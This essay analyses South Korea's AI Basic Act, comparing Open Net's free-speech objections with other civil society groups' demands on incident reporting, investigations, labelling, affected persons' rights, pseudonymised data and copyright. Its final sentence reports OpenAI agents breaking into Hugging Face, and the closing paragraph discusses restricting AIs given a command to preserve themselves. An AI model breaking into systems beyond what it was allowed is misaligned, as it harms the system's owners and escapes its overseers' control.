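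The ministry has drafted a binding notice on how to comply with Article 32. The draft would require a business to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning about it. A report on the immediate response would be due within seven days of that first report, and a report on the outcome, covering the cause, the damage and a plan to prevent a repeat, within 15 days. In comments on 24 August 2026, BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the ministry to postpone the notice until a working group set up in March had finished reviewing the Act.

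BSA also objected to how the draft assigns responsibility. Fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task, counts towards the compute threshold. A company whose changes pushed someone else's model over the threshold would take on all the duties, including assessing risks from the original training, which it may know very little about. The developer of the original model might have no duties.

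The draft's definition of an incident is the part most relevant to free speech. It includes cases where a risk to basic rights becomes real, and BSA notes that Korea's constitutional rights include the protection of reputation. BSA fears that companies would have to report even inaccurate answers. If a chatbot's false statement about a politician were a safety incident, the company would have to tell a ministry what the chatbot had said and how it would prevent a recurrence. That would give Park a much stronger argument than the compute threshold does. BSA proposes limiting the definition to serious harm, such as death, grave injury or major property damage, which would largely remove the problem.

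### A representative for foreign companies

Article 36 requires certain AI businesses without an address or office in South Korea to appoint a representative there. According to Shin & Kim, the requirement applies if a company's total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won, its AI services brought in at least 10 billion won, or those services averaged more than a million Korean users a day over the last three months of that year. It also applies to a foreign company that the ministry has fined for disobeying a correction order. A company that fails to appoint a representative can be fined.

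Park says human rights advocates have accepted a similar rule for companies that process personal data because such processing puts privacy at risk. He sees no comparable risk in the mere use of AI and points out that domestic AI businesses need no representative. He also objects on free speech grounds, arguing that the rule abolishes a foreign company's right to communicate anonymously with Korean users.

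Because of the thresholds, most of this objection does not apply. A company with a trillion won in revenue cannot easily stay anonymous, and a small foreign publisher falls well below all three thresholds. Domestic firms do not need a representative because the ministry can already find them. The representative only submits safety results, asks the ministry whether a system is high-impact, and supports the high-impact safety measures. None of these tasks involves approving or removing content. The objection could still apply to a free service run by anonymous volunteers abroad if the service had a million Korean users a day.

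Park's concession about personal data narrows the dispute further, because popular chatbots usually process a lot of it. He could reply that data protection law already deals with that risk. The industry group BSA made a modest request in December 2025. It asked the ministry to count only revenue from Korean users and to make clear that the representative is a point of contact and is not liable for the company's conduct.

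### Investigations and orders to stop

The ministry enforces most of these duties through Article 40. It can investigate if it suspects that a business has failed to mark generative output or deepfakes, neglected the safety duties for large models, or breached the high-impact duties in Article 34. A report or complaint is enough to start an investigation, according to Shin & Kim. Officials can inspect premises and demand data. If they find a breach, the ministry can order the business to stop and correct it. The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, according to Cooley.

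Park regards the use of AI as a communicative activity, so he sees a danger of prior restraint. He writes that top courts in many countries have held that an administrative body may not restrict such activity without judicial review. His examples include *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, a 1963 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a state commission that had pressed distributors to stop selling books it found objectionable. Under Article 40, a ministry could likewise order someone to stop communicating.

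He then qualifies the argument, saying that free speech is not absolute and that administrative bodies may regulate it under certain conditions. He adds that safety measures target "substantive evils" rather than speech, and that labelling rules do not directly block anything.

Park's concession is sound for labels. A company that has left the mark off its videos can add it and keep operating, and the ministry does not need to judge what the videos show, whereas the commission in *Bantam Books* objected to the books themselves. But Park concedes too much on safety. If the ministry suspended a popular chatbot over a safety breach, it would also interrupt its users' lawful writing and research, whatever the ministry's motive. The company could go to court, but in Korea a lawsuit does not automatically suspend an administrative order, so the service might stay offline during the case.

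Businesses dislike Article 40 for reasons of their own. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* describes their fear in April 2025 that one investigation could cripple a start-up. The government promised exceptions in the decree, and the industry asked for clear criteria. By October the science minister was considering a grace period for investigations, according to The Asia Business Daily. The ministry later granted one, which delays investigations but leaves the power to conduct them unchanged.

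BSA's proposals from December 2025 come closer to Park's concern. BSA wanted officials to have reasonable grounds to believe a breach had occurred before investigating, rather than a complaint alone, and to get a court's permission before inspecting premises. That would protect companies from intrusive searches, but a suspension order damages speech more than an inspection does. Requiring a court's approval before the ministry takes a service offline would meet most of Park's objection, and the ministry could still order a company to add a missing label.

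## How Open Net's position compares with that of other civil society groups

K.S. Park thinks the Science ministry's power to investigate companies and order them to stop could be a prior restraint, but the digital rights group Jinbonet counts it among the few things civil society won. Park worries mainly about people who use AI to speak, while Jinbonet and its allies worry about people who are evaluated with AI that others use.

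### What the other groups asked for

Jinbonet, the Institute for Digital Rights, the digital committee of MINBYUN (an association of progressive lawyers) and the watchdog group PSPD wrote the joint opinion of October 2024 on the eleven bills then pending. They wanted an AI law. In May 2021, 120 civil society groups had called for one with a national supervisor, risk assessment and a way to obtain redress, according to an APC article by Jinbonet's president, Byoung-il Oh.

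The groups fought the merged bill of February 2023 because it contained almost none of this. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ministry later told companies in a closed meeting that it had "minimally incorporated" civil society's views. By then the groups were drafting their own bill. *South Korean civic groups to draft own AI bill* (Yoo, 2024) reported that an alliance of 14 groups planned to submit it soon. The groups' bill reached the Assembly only as a petition, on 3 December 2024, a week after the science committee had approved the merged text.

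Chang blames lobbying. In Kim Seong-yi's interview with her, *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), she says members of the reviewing subcommittee had filed nearly identical bills, a tactic she had seen the insurance industry use. Eight of the eleven bills did define high-risk fields in much the same way. But the main government-backed bill also closely resembled the merged text of 2023, so lawmakers may simply have copied that text.

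The four groups' joint opinion made three main demands:

- **Banned uses.** The groups wanted the law to prohibit practices such as social scoring, predictive policing and building face databases from pictures on the internet. They argued that companies would resist a ban once they had built such systems. The government replied that only the EU had bans and that they could hold back the industry.
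- **Penalties.** They wanted sanctions for companies that neglect their duties on high-risk AI, though they accepted that lawmakers would first have to define those duties more precisely.
- **Rights and remedies for affected persons.** People should learn that AI is judging them, receive an explanation, be able to object, and have an authority to complain to.

Chang and colleagues welcomed the Act's definition of an affected person, the general principle that such people should receive an explanation, and the right to file complaints. But the Act bans nothing and sets out no procedure for getting the explanation. It also exempts AI used only for defence or national security, which the National Intelligence Service had asked for.

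A year later the debate turned to the enforcement decree. Korean CSOs' *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*, a joint statement of 29 December 2025, backed the commission's call to protect job applicants, patients and borrowers. It also urged lowering the compute threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, because no model in Korea reached the higher figure.

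Open Net signed neither text. The 2024 opinion came from the four groups alone, and the signatories of the 2025 statement included unions, consumer organisations and a coalition for freedom of expression. Jinbonet is not listed among the 2025 signatories either, although a "Digital Justice Network" is. Open Net may not have been asked to sign, or may have been busy, so its absence does not show that it disagreed. Nor does its absence show whether it belonged to the larger coalitions of 2021 and July 2024.

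### Point by point

Park's side of the comparison comes from his own chapter and talks.

| Issue | The four groups and their allies | K.S. Park |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Add duties for organisations that use AI on people; narrow the security exemption | The Act covers too many goods and services |
| High-impact AI | Lengthen the list and ban the worst uses | An extra layer of rules "seems reasonable" in his chapter; doubtful in his Nashville speech |
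| Labelling | Keep it and add disclosure about training data | It is compelled speech |
| Penalties | Punish breaches directly | Does not ask for more; worries about official control of expression |
| Affected persons | Give them enforceable rights | Mentions the lack of a remedy as something "some argue" |

Like Open Net, the four groups thought the bills defined AI too broadly, since "human intellectual abilities" realised electronically would include translation software that predates neural networks. They got the narrower OECD definition they wanted. Park's objection is to a different definition, that of AI products and services.

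Open Net and the other groups differ more clearly on labelling. The other groups support it and want companies to disclose, in outline, what data they trained on and how they dealt with copyright and privacy. They argue that without this disclosure, people cannot find out whether a company has infringed their rights. Park also wants better privacy for those people, but he has not proposed such a disclosure duty, which would be awkward to reconcile with his argument about compelled speech.

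They also differ over how far AI can be explained. In a talk on 27 October 2025, which Open Net posted, Park said there was a "fundamental limit on explainability". Chang has argued against that view for years. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, she recalls that Korean engineers and companies used it to argue against regulation.

Chang wants companies to keep records that a regulator can inspect, not to publish their source code, which few people could understand. She told Kim that when the data protection authority asked the maker of the chatbot Lee Luda how many children under 14 had data in its training set, the company said it had not recorded the number. A duty to keep such records would work even if nobody could explain the model, so Park's point does not defeat her proposal.

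### The journalist and the hospital

Park fears that the Act covers a journalist who polishes an article with ChatGPT. Chang says the Act's worst fault is that it exempts organisations that use AI on other people. In her example, a global company develops a general model, the Korean telecoms firm KT adapts it, and a hospital buys the result to diagnose patients. Under the ministry's rules, the developer and KT have duties, but the hospital does not because it is only a user. A patient who is misdiagnosed therefore cannot use the Act to demand an explanation from the hospital.

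Her other example is a public body that was asked why it had rejected a job candidate. It replied that an outside company had supplied the software and that the software had given the candidate a B. She says EU law would require the organisation using the system to explain the decision and keep documents.

These two complaints conflict as descriptions of how the law now works. Park reads "AI business" as covering anyone who uses AI to provide a service, which would include both the hospital and the journalist. The ministry reads it as covering only those who supply AI, which would exclude both. Park was interpreting the statute, while Chang was looking at the ministry's draft rules three months later. The four groups had raised this problem in October 2024, when they asked whether a hospital would count as a business or a user under the bills.

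Both can still be right about how the law should change. The ministry's distinction depends on who supplies AI to whom, which has little to do with how much harm a use can cause. Lawmakers could impose duties on organisations that use AI to make serious decisions about people without imposing them on writers. Park's proportionality test allows this, because he accepts extra rules where automated decisions carry serious risks. Chang separates AI that creates content from AI that evaluates people, and says much of the latter is high-risk.

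One of Park's own examples, from the October talk, supports her side. Korean police used a legal AI tool and then dismissed a child welfare complaint by citing a case that did not exist. On the ministry's reading, the police would probably be a user, and the complainant would be an affected person with no claim against them under the Act.

Chang's description needs qualifying, because Korea's data protection law lets people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights, or demand an explanation of it. Chang and colleagues discuss this rule. It would help a candidate rejected by software alone, but not a patient whose doctor had looked at the AI's result before deciding.

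### Industry's case for delay

Companies reached some of Park's conclusions for different reasons. In Asia Business Daily's *K-Internet Chairman Calls for Postponement of AI Basic Act Regulations*, Sungho Park, chair of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, asked in April 2025 for a three-year delay, though he was not sure that postponement alone was the best solution. His association's members include Naver, Kakao, Google Korea and Meta. He argued that deepfakes did not justify marking all AI output, and gave the hypothetical example of a short voice clip with a ten-second disclaimer.

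K.S. Park would agree that the labelling duty is too broad. But the industry's example is about a label spoiling a product, a problem that a hidden mark would largely solve. Park objects to the state making people disclose how they produced their speech, and a hidden mark only partly addresses that. A delay would not help him much either, since the same duty would apply three years later. Neither he nor Open Net is known to have called for postponing the Act.

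The four groups would lose most from a delay. In an article on the finished Act, published by APC, Oh says Korean civil society wanted a law quickly because employers and police were already introducing AI. Companies spoke of a "golden opportunity" to develop the technology, and Oh feared that Korea would miss its chance to govern AI.

Park's wider programme would also displease some large companies. He supports letting people move their data between platforms. To break up what he calls data monopoly, he would go further and require platforms to work with one another, which means Naver and Kakao would have to open themselves to competitors.

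### What Open Net proposes instead

In its 2025 talks, Open Net argued that governing AI means governing the data it learns from. Park's first proposal is to make training data more diverse. He suggests that Amazon's hiring data probably contained too few successful female executives, and says AI can work for everyone only if everyone's data is in it.

Park's second proposal is to curate the training data. He compares training a model to teaching a child from textbooks, and cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became racist and sexist after learning from Twitter. He wants civic groups and developers to decide together what to remove. The law might require them to do this, but he thinks the government should have no say in what they remove, because he fears models that give no answers about Tiananmen Square.

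It is hard to see how such a law would work. A regulator checking whether a developer had removed enough hate and falsehood would have to judge content, which Park wants to prevent, but the duty would mean little if nobody checked. An independent body might help, but he has not described one. The proposal is also difficult to reconcile with his objection to Article 32, since it would require every developer to clean its data even if nobody had shown that its model was dangerous.

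The third proposal is wider access to data, so that smaller developers can train models too. In the Nashville speech that Open Net posted, Park praised Current AI, an initiative launched in France to pool data from several governments, and complained that Korean court decisions were still unavailable for machine learning. In December he warned that talk of "AI sovereignty" could be used to justify keeping data inside a country, which makes censorship and surveillance easier. He gave the example of Dokdo, islets that both Korea and Japan claim, and argued that global models will not reflect Korea's view of the dispute if they are never trained on Korean material (Open Net, 2025).

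These ideas could make a hiring tool fairer before anyone uses it, but a person the tool has already rejected would still need the rights that Chang wants. Open Net's programme therefore works better as an addition to the other groups' demands than as a replacement for them.

### Pseudonymised data and copyright

Park's most detailed proposal concerns pseudonymisation, which means removing identifying details from records so that researchers can use them without knowing whose they are. Korean law allows scientific research on such data without consent, and it used to deny people the right to see any pseudonymised data about them or halt its use. In response, civil society groups won an absolute ban on re-identifying anyone.

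According to Park's chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, the ban backfired because when people asked whether a study had used their records, or wanted to withdraw them, the holders said the ban stopped them from finding out. Some civil society groups now want a moratorium on all pseudonymisation. In July 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that pseudonymising data does not count as processing it, so people have no right to stop it.

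Park would let holders re-identify a person who wants to exercise these rights. Park would also treat pseudonymisation as processing, but without requiring consent. Open Net says it submitted a bill for an exception to the ban on re-identification about two years before Park's September 2025 talk, but the bill did not succeed. An earlier demand succeeded, and the law now limits people's rights only over data pseudonymised for research, archiving or statistics.

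He blames civil society for part of this problem, but like Chang, he wants people to be able to keep their data out of AI training. Chang would prefer separate consent for that use, though she admits that asking everyone in advance is difficult when models learn from so much data.

On copyright, Park compares training to reading, which needs no permission. He relies on the rule that copyright protects expression but not ideas, and on exhaustion, the principle that a rights holder who has been paid for a copy cannot charge again when somebody enjoys it. The first argument is stronger, because exhaustion covers a particular lawfully made copy, whereas developers usually make new copies to train a model, often of pages they have not paid for. Korea has had a US-style fair use clause since 2012, and Park expects American rulings to influence how Korean courts apply the clause to AI.

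The Assembly has since made more personal data available, though not in the way Park proposed. PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), a notice from the data protection authority, describes an amendment passed on 20 August 2026. The amendment lets developers use personal data lawfully collected for another purpose if pseudonymised or anonymised data would not be enough, or if AI development in the public interest requires it. The authority must review each use, although it plans a shorter procedure for cases like ones it has already reviewed. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation.

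Developers will therefore sometimes be able to skip pseudonymisation. The notice mentions no new right to withdraw data and no change to the re-identification ban. Before the plan passed, Chang said it could amount to dismantling the core principles of data protection. Park wanted developers to have more data and people to keep a right to object, but the notice provides only for more data.

### Does AI only return likely answers?

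Park justifies his focus on data by describing AI as a machine that gives "the most statistically probable answer" to a question. This is roughly right for language models, which assign probabilities to possible next pieces of text and choose among them. But after teaching a model to predict existing text, developers train it further by rewarding good answers, which changes what it is likely to produce. Its most probable answer may therefore be rare in the data or absent from it.

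In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). No training data could have contained the proof, because nobody had one. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) after computers checked every step. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

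The proof supports Park's argument that AI automates thinking, but it weakens his chapter's claim that the main change is that novices can now do what only experts could do before, because no expert had managed this proof. If models can do things that no person has done, they may also create dangers that nobody would find by inspecting the training data, so somebody has to test the finished system. Training data still matters a great deal for a hiring tool that learns from an employer's past decisions.

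Park does not think data rules are enough for every future system either. After the October talk, he and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, agreed on the need for what he calls "singularity control", which would restrict when anyone may give an AI both a command to preserve itself and an independent physical body. This would not cover AIs without bodies, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.
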